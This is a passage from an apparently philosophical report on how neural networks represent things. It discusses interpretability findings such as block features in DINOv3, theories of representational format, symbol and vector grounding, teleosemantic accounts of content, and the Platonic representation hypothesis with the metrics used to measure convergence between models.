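The tests on DINOv3 are better evidence, because nobody knew its structure in advance. The Goodfire team asked how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits when directions work in groups. Specifying which eight of 10,000 three-direction blocks are active takes about 91 bits, compared with about 278 bits to specify which 24 of the same 30,000 directions are active without blocks. If the groups were wrong, the blocks would leave larger errors, and correcting those would use up the savings. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every setting, and blocks of two to four directions did best. When the team allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block still used only about three.

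Several of these dimensions can together represent a single quality, rather than each representing a separate one like hue or brightness. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves, each within a narrow range of orientations. A sparse autoencoder also divides the orientations among many features. Fel and colleagues found one block that covered all 360 degrees. As a curve rotates, the block's activation traces a closed loop through several dimensions, although only the curve's orientation is changing. The loop is not convex in the Euclidean sense, since the point halfway between two opposite orientations need not represent any orientation. As with the hue circle, distances have to be measured along the loop.

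In DINOv3, the team found a block whose strength followed the brightness of computer-made scenes as an artificial sun moved. A block for arches varied smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top. The team also found a block for pretzels in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Moving the activation around inside that block produced pretzels with different twists and knots, so position within the block affects what the generator draws.

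Blocks are partly like words. A block is a repeatable unit that is either active or inactive, and it can be given a name such as "pretzel". But positions within the block don't work like words, because a small change in position represents a slightly different pretzel without adding a new symbol.

### Where the labels come from

The names of all these features come from people or from models trained on human language. In a typical procedure, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) collected the 25 images that activated each feature most strongly, showed each set to the vision-language model GPT-5.5 and asked for a short description of what the images shared. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead names visual features with whichever of 98,619 words activate them most. One feature got the label "British". Its top images included currency, buildings and food, but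 its top words were mostly the names of cities.

Such labels can go wrong in several ways. The 25 strongest examples reveal little about the images that activate a feature weakly. A feature may also have no good name, and the procedure will then supply the nearest available one. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature in a language model that was automatically labelled as words for physical actions involving force, although the examples suggested something narrower, verbs that go with parts of the body. An Elsewhere concept is even easier to mislabel. Someone who looked only at where it was active might label it "grass", and would discover the connection with rabbits only by masking the rabbit.

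Even with better labelling, the geometry of a space would not determine what its regions represent. If we flip an idealised hue circle so that red and green change places while yellow and blue stay where they are, all the distances remain the same and every convex region remains convex, so the geometry does not determine which region is red. The loop of curve orientations would likewise have the same shape if it ran the other way round. As Scholz explains, Gärdenfors does not rely on geometry alone, because he holds that conceptual spaces form through interaction with the world and that people adjust them to one another when they communicate. A network also needs something outside the geometry to connect a region with red things, such as the causes of its activations, its training or the way people use it.

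## The view that machine formats match neither words nor pictures

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani argue that sentences, paintings and maps are poor models for the states inside a brain or a neural network, because people make them for other people to interpret. People don't read patch vectors, and explaining inner formats by conventions would be circular, since people need inner states to follow conventions. They therefore identify formats by what a system can do with its vehicles (the states that carry content), whether or not those formats resemble any symbols that people use.

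### What public symbols and inner states have in common

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *Frames of Discovery and the Formats of Cognitive Representation*, accept that public and inner representations share some features. Each has content, a physical vehicle, a connection between the two, and a system that uses it to represent. But every representation must have these features, so sharing them is no reason to expect shared formats.

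Another difference is that culture shapes public pictures, while evolution and development shape the vehicles in a brain. In one comparison of children's drawings, over 70% of those from Islamic countries in the Middle East showed the human torso as a rectangle, compared with under 4% of those from the United States, Australia, Europe and New Guinea. The processes that use the brain's vehicles respond mechanically, without interpreting anything.

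Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think the comparison with language has already misled research on vision. People can track four or five moving shapes among others, even when the shapes change colour or form. Some theorists conclude that the visual system has a counterpart of the word "this", which picks out an object without describing it. Andrew Rubner and Vernazzani suggest instead that vision tracks an object by a set of properties, and that two appearances can count as the same object only if their sets overlap. If a red rectangle becomes a green triangle as it crosses the screen, its continuous path can link the two. This alternative is incomplete, because overlap alone doesn't determine which object is the target when several on the screen share its colour and shape.

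### Content, vehicle or mapping

Theories of format fall into three families, depending on whether they take content, vehicles or the mapping between them to determine the format. John Haugeland's theory is an example of the content family. Haugeland distinguished three kinds of representation:

- Logical representations, such as sentences, represent "absolute" elements, which stand by themselves.
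- Iconic representations, such as pictures, represent "relative" elements, which depend on their relations to other elements.
- Distributed representations represent "associative" elements, which similarity or learned responses link together.

Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* quotes Haugeland's comparison of the sentence "the Earth is round" with a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background. The sentence identifies an object and one of its properties. According to Haugeland, the silhouette represents only a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true but the silhouette would be wrong. A viewer therefore needs background knowledge to infer from the pattern that the Earth is round. Haugeland also distinguishes representing from recording. A photograph of a written description records the writing, and a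 reader can recover the description from it, but the photograph does not represent what the description is about.

The argument relies on Haugeland's unusual definition of "content": the object as it is represented to be. If content is simply the object, a sentence and a silhouette can have the same content, so something else must distinguish their formats.

Vehicle theories classify formats by their vehicles, the things that carry content. A digital computer has a discrete format because its vehicles come in separate types, and a mercury thermometer has an analogue one because its column varies continuously. Mapping theories classify formats by the rule that connects vehicles with contents. Greenberg shows the appeal of this approach with two rules for a fuel dial, one orderly and one scrambled, that pair the same settings with the same contents in different ways. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani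 hold a vehicle theory, but they judge theories by their usefulness to cognitive science and AI rather than by how well they fit intuitions about pictures and sentences.

### A format as a computational profile

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani claim that a format is the computational profile of a representational system, or of part of one, and that two sorts of constraint fix this profile. *Inner constraints* limit the values that a vehicle can take. *Outer constraints* are the ways in which the values of some vehicles limit the values of others.

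They illustrate inner and outer constraints with action figures. One toy's arm can stop at any angle, while another's clicks between a few positions. In a cheap toy, moving one leg may also move the other. The arm's range of positions is like an inner constraint, and the link between the legs is like an outer one.

The voltage in a computer circuit varies smoothly, but the parts that read it distinguish just two ranges, so the circuit can register only two values.

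A single process can pass through several formats. The brain seems to store mainly the gist of a birthday party, such as that it was in the afternoon and that other children came. During recall, it fills in details like the shape of the cake from other stored knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani describe this using graded versions of Goodman's density and repleteness. The original perception has many possible values along many dimensions, the gist has fewer of both, and recall increases both again. They admit that too little is known about the brain's vehicles to specify these formats exactly.

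### Are place cells a map?

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain, that fire when the animal is in particular places. Researchers often say these cells help form a "cognitive map", but Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani describe them without mentioning space. Each cell has a range of firing rates, which later processes sort into groups, treating all the rates in a group alike. These groups are the inner constraints. The outer constraints are probabilities. For instance, if one cell has a high rate, certain others are likely to have at least a medium one. The whole system is a "partially connected stochastic array" of vehicles.

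They give three reasons against calling this array a map:

1. Cells that respond to neighbouring places need not be neighbours in the brain. What corresponds to nearness is the cells' tendency to activate one another.
2. The links between the cells are largely a matter of chance, unlike the links between marks on a map.
3. The same system also seems to serve tasks that have nothing to do with places, such as judging distances between abstract concepts.

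The objection about where the cells lie applies only to a literal map. Camp holds that physically different things can share the same functional pattern, so a map-like structure could exist in patterns of co-activation. The abstract tasks don't settle the question either, because people also use spatial diagrams to show things that aren't spatial, such as descent in a family tree.

Klein (2025) takes a more flexible approach in *What do Language Models Model?*, defining a format by the operations it allows and by what those operations leave unchanged. Programmers can build one format out of another, for example a network of linked points out of simple lookup tables. Klein suggests that any maps in the brain are "derived" formats of this kind, built from the basic operations of neurons. Calling place cells a map is then a hypothesis about the operations they allow, for example that the animal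 can use them to work out a new route. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani could accept much of this, since they allow comparisons with public symbols as a first guess that researchers later correct.

### Two image networks compared

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani do not analyse specific image networks, so the following comparison is this report's extension of their account. It compares a simple convolutional network with 3 by 3 filters to the smallest Vision Transformer, and counts the vector at each grid position as a vehicle.

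| | Convolutional network | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Places that can affect a vector in one layer | The 3 by 3 block around it | All 196 patches |
| How much each place counts | Learned weights, the same for every image | Attention weights, computed anew for each image |
| Normalisation | A rescaling that training has fixed | A rescaling based on the vector's own numbers |
| Source of position | Connections between neighbouring places | A position vector added to each patch |

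After n convolutional layers, a value depends on a square 2n + 1 places wide. If the grid kept its full size, a value near the centre of a photograph 224 pixels square would depend on every pixel only after 112 layers. Real networks need far fewer because they shrink the grid along the way. In the transformer, the tyre's vector can draw on every patch after one attention layer. Its attention weights must sum to one, so a larger weight on the frame leaves less for everything else.

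Normalisation keeps the numbers in a network within a convenient range. Vision Transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation σ, giving (x − μ)/σ. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the difference in size doesn't affect the attention layer that receives the result. But the network also carries the original vector past that layer, so the difference isn't lost altogether. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation. After training, it rescales each number separately, using averages collected during training.

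The account also leaves unclear what counts as a single vehicle. Layer normalisation, for example, ties the 768 entries of a vector to one another, which is an inner constraint if the whole vector is the vehicle but an outer constraint if each entry is a separate vehicle. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, takes the representations to be patterns of activation across a layer. On that view, even the links between patches would be inner constraints. The total set of constraints is the same however we divide it, so the ambiguity may not matter much for identifying a format.

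The two networks differ most in how they handle position. Klein proves that a transformer without masking (which would stop each position from drawing on later ones) satisfies T(PX) = P·T(X), where X is the list of input vectors and P is any reshuffling of it. So if we shuffle the 196 patch vectors after adding the position vectors, the network produces the same outputs in shuffled order. Shuffling a feature map, by contrast, makes the next filter combine the wrong neighbours. Because each patch vector carries its own position, the transformer's input has neither the word order of a sentence nor the fixed layout of a photograph.

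The format can change again inside a language model. If the model masks image tokens as well as text, a patch at the top of the photograph can't use information from one at the bottom, although it could in the encoder. Klein argues that masked transformers support at most list-like formats, because later words can't change how the model has processed earlier ones. Klein concedes that this argument isn't conclusive, but suspects that transformers without masking have the same limit. The Vision Transformer gives some reason to doubt this, because its learned position vectors reflect both rows and columns, and Klein considers a two-dimensional array richer than a list. However, the later layers may not keep the array intact.

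### Does every architecture have its own format?

A network with 5 by 5 filters has different constraints from one with 3 by 3 filters. If every such difference made a new format, "format" would mean little more than "architecture". There is also evidence, cited by Klein, that the early attention layers of image transformers learn to do something very like convolution. A profile based on what the architecture permits would separate these transformers from convolutional networks, but one based on what the networks learn to do might group their early layers together.

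A single network may also contain several formats. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory finds content both in directions in a transformer's embedding space and in distances between activations, which attention heads compute. Some ways of numbering tokens, by contrast, share no structure with what the tokens represent.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani reply that a theory of format should help explain what a system does in terms of the transformations available to it, and why some tasks are easier in one format than in another. It should also guide research, so its grouping must be neither too coarse nor too fine, and it must explain clearly how formats relate to content, vehicles and computation. They therefore treat formats as clusters of similar profiles with fuzzy edges, and divide them as finely as the purpose of the explanation requires. If no grouping proved useful,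 they would give up the notion of format.

This is a reasonable reply, but it could justify almost any grouping unless something besides the researcher's purpose limits the choice. Klein's test supplies a limit. Suppose we want to explain why a network recognises a bicycle in different parts of a picture. The networks with 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters belong together because in both the pattern of activation moves with the bicycle. The researcher chooses what to explain, but whether the networks share this property is a mathematical fact.

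### Baboon ranks and the limits of a format

The account may also lose the link between a representation's format and what it can express. A sentence can deny that there is a bicycle by the wall, but an ordinary photograph has no obvious way to do that. Boyle (2019), in *Mapping the Minds of Others*, takes formats to differ in expressive power as well as in formal features. A computational profile, however, describes only vehicles, not what they represent.

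Camp's baboon example helps test this objection. The females in a troop belong to ranked families, and each also has a rank within her family, where younger adult sisters usually outrank older ones. Penn Today's *The Jane Austen world of baboon society* describes how Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played recorded calls that simulated fights. The baboons seemed surprised when a low-ranking female appeared to challenge a higher-ranking one. Camp's *A language of baboon thought?* (2009) reports that Cheney and Seyfarth concluded that baboons have a language of thought.

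Camp proposes the tree diagram as an alternative, to explain how baboons keep up with changes in rank. Suppose a family of three females rises above another family of three. Two branches of the tree change places, whereas in a list of sentences such as "X outranks Y", nine sentences need correcting. The advantage is smaller if the language also includes sentences such as "family A outranks family B", because then only one sentence changes. But the animal would have to infer each individual relation when it needed it.

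The tree would also explain why baboons' behaviour in other tasks suggests much weaker abilities, which would be puzzling if they had a full language of thought. In an abstract for a talk at Rutgers University's cognitive science centre (RuCCS, 2009), Camp argues that a medium can be propositional, discrete, rule-governed, open-ended and hierarchical and still express far less than a language. There is some evidence of such limits in geometry. *Comparing Geometric Shape Representations in Humans and Baboons* (2026) notes that early experiments, which asked humans and baboons to find the odd shape out, suggested that a language of thought for geometric shapes might be unique to humans.

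Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani count this explanation of limits as a virtue of appealing to formats, so they can't treat expressive power as irrelevant. Their account can explain part of that power. Sentences can state that A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, but a tree that shows rank by the order of its branches can't, because of how its positions constrain one another. Those constraints don't determine that the tree represents rank, since a tree with the same constraints could represent the folders on a computer.

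## What makes a machine's internal state about anything

A tree diagram could represent baboon ranks, computer folders or nothing. The same is true of the vector at the tyre's position in the bicycle photograph. If that vector isn't about anything, there is no point in asking whether it represents the tyre as a word or a picture does. All five views therefore need an account of content, but they don't agree on one. Newell and Simon required only that a system's behaviour depend on the object. Goodman held that symbols refer but did not explain how reference starts. Gärdenfors appealed to people's interaction with the world.

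### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared symbolic AI programs to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary, where entries lead only to other entries and never to the things the words refer to. A program's rules could link the symbol APPLE to FRUIT and RED, but in his view only the people who read the symbols connected them with actual fruit.

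Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to two kinds of non-symbolic representation. *Iconic* representations are transformed copies of the patterns that objects project onto the senses. *Categorical* representations keep only the features that stay the same across a category, which lets a system identify something as an apple. A name attached to a categorical representation is grounded, and other names can build on it. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". Harnad expected neural networks to supply the categorical representations and a symbolic program to do the rest. A vision-language model is roughly similar, with an image encoder as the sensory part, though its language model is not a classical symbol system.

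### The same problem for vectors

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't remove the difficulty, because a network that turns vectors into other vectors could be just as cut off from apples. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

1. Referential grounding connects a representation to what it represents, such as "dog" to dogs.
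2. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog.
3. Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
4. Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
5. Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts, such as a medical database.

In their view, only referential grounding solves the problem. Harnad's proposal is a form of sensorimotor grounding, which links one inner state to another but does not explain what makes an inner image of a dog about dogs. If the image is about dogs because it resembles them, then resemblance grounds the image, and that claim needs its own defence.

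Their account of referential grounding comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content by function. The final version of the paper (2026) gives two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection, through evolution or learning, must have given it the function of carrying that information. For instance, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them to do this. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

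Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text-only language models can meet both conditions. They can meet the first because the people who wrote the training text interacted with the world, so the text carries information about it. Most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is second-hand in the same way. For the second condition, the two philosophers rely mainly on the later stage of training, when developers reward factually accurate answers. An inner state that persists because it helps to produce true answers has a function that concerns more than text. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough. A network trained only on records of Othello games developed directions in its activations for whether a square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When experimenters edited the activations to flip a piece, the network's predicted moves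 changed to fit the altered board.

### Why images may not be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, a poor candidate for referential grounding, even though a photograph of a bicycle preserves some of its shape and a description only puts that shape into words. CLIP links word vectors with picture vectors, which is a limited kind of sensorimotor grounding, but they think its training doesn't give it functions that concern the world.

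CLIP's training objective gives this verdict some support, because it rewards the model for matching each picture with the text that came with it. Suppose a batch contains two photographs of bicycles leaning on walls, and the second photograph's caption is also true of the first. Training still counts matching that caption with the first photograph as a mistake. If a website has captioned a bicycle "my new motorbike", training counts the false caption as correct. Truth matters to the objective only because most captions are roughly true.

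However, the verdict is hard to reconcile with the Othello example, where the argument was that tracking the board is the most efficient way to predict moves. A photograph's contents are also a very good guide to its caption, so caption matching could select for states that track bicycles. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that Othello has strict rules and a fixed set of pieces, whereas photographs come from an open-ended world. This difference makes it harder to find out what the training selected for, but it doesn't show that the training selected for nothing outside the data.

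Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same test to robots. SayCan used a language model to plan a robot's actions, but its developers didn't train the language model on whether those actions succeeded, so the robot's body added nothing to the model's grounding. Systems such as RT-2 do learn to turn camera images and instructions into successful movements, which plausibly gives some of their states new functions. In a later post on their paper, they add that a model given pixels will represent only patterns of pixels unless it has "the right learning history". By this reasoning, a vision-language model could acquire such a history if its developers rewarded it for accurate answers about photographs.

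### The unit that fires for apples and some tomatoes

A theory of content also has to determine *which* thing a state represents. Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem shows why this is difficult. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a brain state that dogs normally cause but a horse in poor light can also cause. A theory has to explain why the state represents dogs, and not dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light.

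A unit in an image classifier might similarly fire for 90 out of 100 photographs of apples and 20 out of 100 photographs of tomatoes. Those 20 tomatoes are all round, red and without a visible stalk. Across all 200 photographs, the unit's firing raises the probability of an apple from 50% to 90/110, or about 82%, and lowers the probability of a tomato from 50% to about 18%, so it carries information about both.

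On a simple **causal theory**, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Apples and round red tomatoes both reliably cause this unit to fire, so it represents apples-or-round-red-tomatoes, and firing at such a tomato isn't an error. The theory also doesn't determine whether the unit represents the apple, the light it reflects or the resulting pattern of pixels, since all three cause the firing. Restricting the theory to ideal conditions helps only if we can specify those conditions without already knowing that the unit is for apples.

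Fodor's solution was that false cases depend on true ones. Tomatoes would make the unit fire only because apples do, and apples would still make it fire if tomatoes didn't. A classifier may lack this one-way dependence. If the unit responds to both fruits through the same detectors for redness and roundness, damaging those detectors would stop it from responding to either.

On a **structural theory**, a state's content depends on how it is related to other states. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) discusses one such proposal, Anders Søgaard's suggestion to ground a language model's word vectors by matching them to a vision model's vectors for objects. There is evidence that the two spaces can have the same geometry. A single unit has too little structure for such a match, so the theory has to consider the classifier's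 whole pattern of activation for each fruit. Suppose the patterns for apples and tomatoes are a distance of 1 apart, and each is a distance of 2 from the pattern for pears. As with the flipped hue circle, swapping apples and tomatoes leaves all the distances the same, so they can't determine which of the two patterns represents apples. Adding bananas, peppers and cherries would probably rule out the swap, but it might not rule out a match with slightly different categories, such as round red fruit in general.

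On a **teleosemantic theory**, what the unit represents depends on how the network was trained. Suppose the training photographs included correctly labelled tomatoes, and the unit mainly raises the score for "apple". Its response to apples reduced the network's errors, while its response to tomatoes increased them. The unit persists because of its response to apples, so it represents apples, and its response to tomatoes is a mistake.

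The answer depends on the training history. If the training set contained no tomatoes, the history gives no reason to prefer "apple" to "round red fruit" as what the unit represents. Landau and Keren stress that a state's function depends on the parts of the system that use it as well as on its causes, so what later layers do with the unit also matters. The unit might raise the scores for both "apple" and "tomato", while a second unit, sensitive to stalks and leaves, helps to decide between them. In that case the first unit plausibly represents something round and red, and its response to the tomato is correct.

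| Theory | What determines content | What the unit represents | Is firing for a tomato an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal | Reliable causes | Apples or round red tomatoes | No |
| Structural | Relations to other states | Whatever best fits the unit's place in the pattern | Only if the best fit excludes tomatoes |
| Teleosemantic | What training selected the unit to track, and how later layers use it | Apples, if training penalised the response to tomatoes | Yes, in that case |

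The teleosemantic theory does best here because it allows for error and because researchers can check the facts it appeals to, such as the training set and the unit's outgoing connections. It doesn't always yield a single answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about determinate content are misguided if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. Having more than one answer is acceptable when "apple" and "round red fruit" would explain the classifier's behaviour equally well. But they also want a theory that explains misrepresentation, and whether the unit misrepresents the tomato depends on which description we choose. In their later post they suggest networks may have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts. The unit's content might then be an unnamed category that includes most apples and a few tomatoes.

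Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to argue that similarity between models cannot determine what any internal state represents. Different networks often treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, which supporters of the Platonic representation hypothesis interpret as a sign that the networks are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren's objection is that two classifiers could agree closely because both confuse apples with round red tomatoes, and we would still not know whether the unit in either of them represented apples.

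### Identical networks with different histories

Appealing to history has the odd consequence that two identical networks can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", a network whose random starting values happen to equal those of a fully trained model. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but on their theory its states would represent nothing, because no learning had given them functions. They adapted the case from Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that a lightning strike creates by chance. Landau and Keren describe the philosopher Nicholas Shea's response that such a being would start to acquire content once it learned from success and failure.

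The case matters for theories of format because the trained classifier and its accidental twin have the same computational profile, so everything Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani use to identify a format is present in both. If the twin's states have no content, that profile isn't a format of representation. History is relevant to whether the tomato response is a mistake *for the network* or only a result that people dislike, even though it makes no difference to what the network does now. The current weights may not settle that question.

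### Is selection on data enough?

In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad replies mainly to the abstract of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper. He accepts that most words can get their meaning indirectly, through other words. In an earlier study of dictionaries, he and his colleagues found that about 1,000 grounded words are enough to define all the rest. But those 1,000 need *direct* grounding, which requires the ability to recognise and handle the things they refer to. Harnad thinks an autonomous robot might achieve this, but that a text-only chatbot could not.

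An apple classifier meets half of Harnad's requirements, because it can recognise apples but can't pick one up. It isn't clear why a unit would need handling to be involved in order to be about apples, since people can think about the Moon without being able to move it. Harnad is partly asking a different question, whether words mean anything *to* the system, while Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that grounded states don't amount to understanding.

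In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), Florin Cojocariu instead attacks the second condition, arguing that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals such as frogs. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so the world itself selects for accurate detectors. Training selects a language model for producing suitable text, and even when human raters reward factual accuracy, the model depends on the raters' connection with the world. A frog's detector also stops firing when the fly leaves, whereas a language model's states respond only to text. Cojocariu imagines settlers taking a language model to Mars, where it still suggests stepping outside for fresh air.

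Much of this doesn't apply to a model with a camera. If someone removes the apple, the unit stops firing, and on Mars the model's activations would change with the landscape even if its labels were wrong. The objection that the model borrows its standards from people still applies, because people wrote the labels "apple" and "tomato". Cojocariu also denies that a camera would help, arguing that real grounding needs a series of encounters that matter to the organism, which training on large batches of data doesn't provide. This may be a reasonable requirement for experience or concern, but it seems too strong for content, because we can explain how the apple unit could be right or wrong without it.

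### Reading networks without representations

In *An Alternative to Cognitivism* (2023), Pierre Beckmann, Guillaume Köstner and Inês Hipólito reject the assumption that all these theories share, which is also the usual interpretation of deep learning, that networks encode representations of external things. They draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience, and propose to describe a network's mechanisms in terms of lived experience without assuming that the network contains inner stand-ins for objects. Cojocariu is sympathetic to a related view in philosophy of mind from Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that a cat stalking a mouse is directed at the mouse without having any state that is true or false of it.

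On a non-representational reading, we can still say that the classifier gave a tomato the wrong label, because people have a standard for labels, but we wouldn't say that a unit inside it misrepresented the tomato. This reading avoids the disjunction problem and is a sensible default for a state that merely correlates with something. It is less attractive when researchers explain an error by tracing it to a particular state. In the Othello case, researchers predicted how the moves would change by treating the altered activations as a description of a different board. A purely mechanical account could list the same changes, but it wouldn't explain as simply why the new moves suited that board.

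### Information that is present and information that the system uses

Some of the disagreement comes from using "representation" for different things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four properties of an internal state:

- It carries information about something.
- The information is useful for the system's goals.
- The information is in a format that later processes could use.
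- The system actually uses it.

Each can occur without some of the others. The signals leaving the eye carry useful information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process them much further before that information is easy to read off. A rat's brain might hold easily readable details about the texture of a maze's walls that don't help it find food.

On the loosest notion of representation, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Machine-learning researchers often use "represent" this way, which is harmless when they only want to compare encodings. But Baker and colleagues note that, on this notion, a neuron that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture all at once. The notion also doesn't account for misrepresentation. Someone wearing glasses that swap left and right misrepresents where things are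 and reaches in the wrong direction, although their visual system carries as much information as before.

A linear probe that finds "apple" in a layer shows only that the information is present and easy to read. To test whether the network uses that information, an experimenter could set a unit that responds to apples to zero and count how many apples the network still labels correctly. A large drop would show that the unit matters for labelling apples. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because other units might carry the same information and compensate.

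Even a large drop would not identify the content, since it would occur whether the unit represented apples or round red things. To distinguish these, the experimenter could show the network green apples and red balls, trace which outputs the unit raises, and check which photographs shaped it in training. Few experiments on vision models go this far, so the evidence that a unit or direction "represents" something usually establishes only the first or third property on the list.

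### How much of this requires denotation?

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe grounding as the way a representation "hooks onto" the world, and their examples include both the word "Paris" and a map of the city. This vocabulary comes from theories of language. Their two conditions, however, require a state to have the function of carrying information about something, and a state can do that without standing for an object as a name does.

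The neuron that detects edges signals that there is an edge at a certain place. That signal can be right or wrong, but it doesn't refer to a particular edge. The apple unit likewise responds the same way to every apple, without picking out a particular one. Saying that it denotes all apples, as Goodman said a dictionary's drawing of an eagle denotes all eagles, wouldn't help explain its errors.

Denotation is even less useful for quantities. If a video generator's internal states place a wall at four metres when it should be at five, we would naturally describe them as inaccurate by a metre, not as failing to refer to the wall. Unlike the truth of a sentence, this accuracy comes in degrees. So a machine's states can be about the world, and can misrepresent it, without having either reference by basic parts or truth, the last two features of the strongest language-centred theory.

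A system that has to keep track of individuals needs something closer to denotation. Suppose a video shows two identical apples rolling behind a screen, and a model has to report which one started on the left. A state that signals "apple" doesn't help, because it fits both. The model needs a state that stays linked to one apple while that apple moves and while it is out of sight, much as object files do in human vision. Experiments on particular systems could show whether that link works like a name or like the overlapping sets of properties that Rubner and Vernazzani propose.

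## Do separately trained image and language models arrive at the same structure?

An image encoder trained without captions still places some photographs close together and others far apart, as a language model does with sentences. If the two arrangements match, image models might have come to organise the world as language does, which would support a language-centred theory even for networks that have never processed a word. Or both kinds of model might have learned patterns in the world that are no more linguistic than visual, which would better suit the geometric view, since that view explains concepts by similarities among things. Agreement wouldn't settle what any state represents, as Landau and Keren's two confused classifiers show, but it could be evidence of how the states are organised.

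### The Platonic hypothesis and how to measure agreement

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on one statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more data, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of things, as photographs and sentences would both be shadows of the same world. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), the team found that if a vision network encodes two pictures similarly, a language model encodes their captions similarly. They also found that more capable language models agreed more closely with vision models.

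Researchers can't compare the vectors number by number, because each network has its own coordinates and often its own vector length. They compare neighbours instead. Take four photographs with captions:

| Item | Nearest photograph | Nearest caption | Same neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A bicycle leans on a wall | 2 | 4 | No |
| 2. A motorbike stands by a wall | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3. A dog runs on a beach | 4 | 4 | Yes |
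| 4. A bicycle lies on a beach | 3 | 1 | No |

The image model groups the photographs by background, while the language model puts the two bicycles together. They agree on two items out of four, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 0.5. In general, the score is the fraction of an item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both spaces, averaged over all items. Here k is 1, and random neighbours would score 1/3 on average. If k were 3, every other item would be a neighbour, so the score would be 1 whatever the models had learned. Huh's team used ten neighbours and 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, for which chance is about 0.01.

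Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of items. If K and L are the two models' tables of similarities, after centring, CKA is Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²). It equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

CKA and nearest-neighbour agreement can both be high for reasons other than shared structure, such as the size of the networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes how Fabian Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the score for randomly paired inputs. After the correction, CKA mostly stopped rising with model size, but nearest-neighbour agreement still rose. They concluded that models share only local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs lie close together. But when *From Plato to Aristotle* prepared the data as Huh's team had, corrected CKA still tended to rise with model size, so whether the overall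 arrangements converge remains an open question.

### Is language what other models converge on?

In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (May 2026), Zhang, Shao and colleagues proposed that the models are converging on the structure of language. The name comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark "The limits of my language mean the limits of my world." The team compared 22 image models, 29 language models and 7 models for point clouds, which record an object's shape as a set of points in space. All but the CLIP models and two of the point-cloud models had learned from only one kind of data.

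Mutual nearest neighbours and CKA give the same score in both directions, so they can't show that one side is approaching the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore used cycle-kNN. It starts from a captioned photograph and finds the k captions nearest to its caption. It then takes the photograph paired with each of those captions and finds the k photographs nearest to that one. The test succeeds if the original photograph is among these.

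In the table above, with k = 1, the caption nearest the dog's belongs to the bicycle on the beach, and the photograph nearest that bicycle's shows the dog, so the trip succeeds. The bicycle by the wall leads to the bicycle on the beach and then to the dog, so its trip fails. The opposite direction uses photographs for the first step and captions for the second. Both directions score 0.5 in this example. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two scores are always equal when k is 1 and no two neighbours are equally near, but the scores can differ when k is larger.

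With k = 10, the average score was 0.577 when the first step used captions and 0.566 when it used photographs. The gap was in the same direction in 530 of the 638 pairings of an image model with a language model. For point clouds, the gap was 0.030 towards language and 0.046 towards images.

A gap of 0.010 means about ten more of the 1,024 items complete the trip in one direction than in the other. The 638 pairings also reuse the same 51 models and the same items, so they are much weaker evidence than 638 independent tests would be. Still, the direction of the gap is consistent enough to need an explanation.

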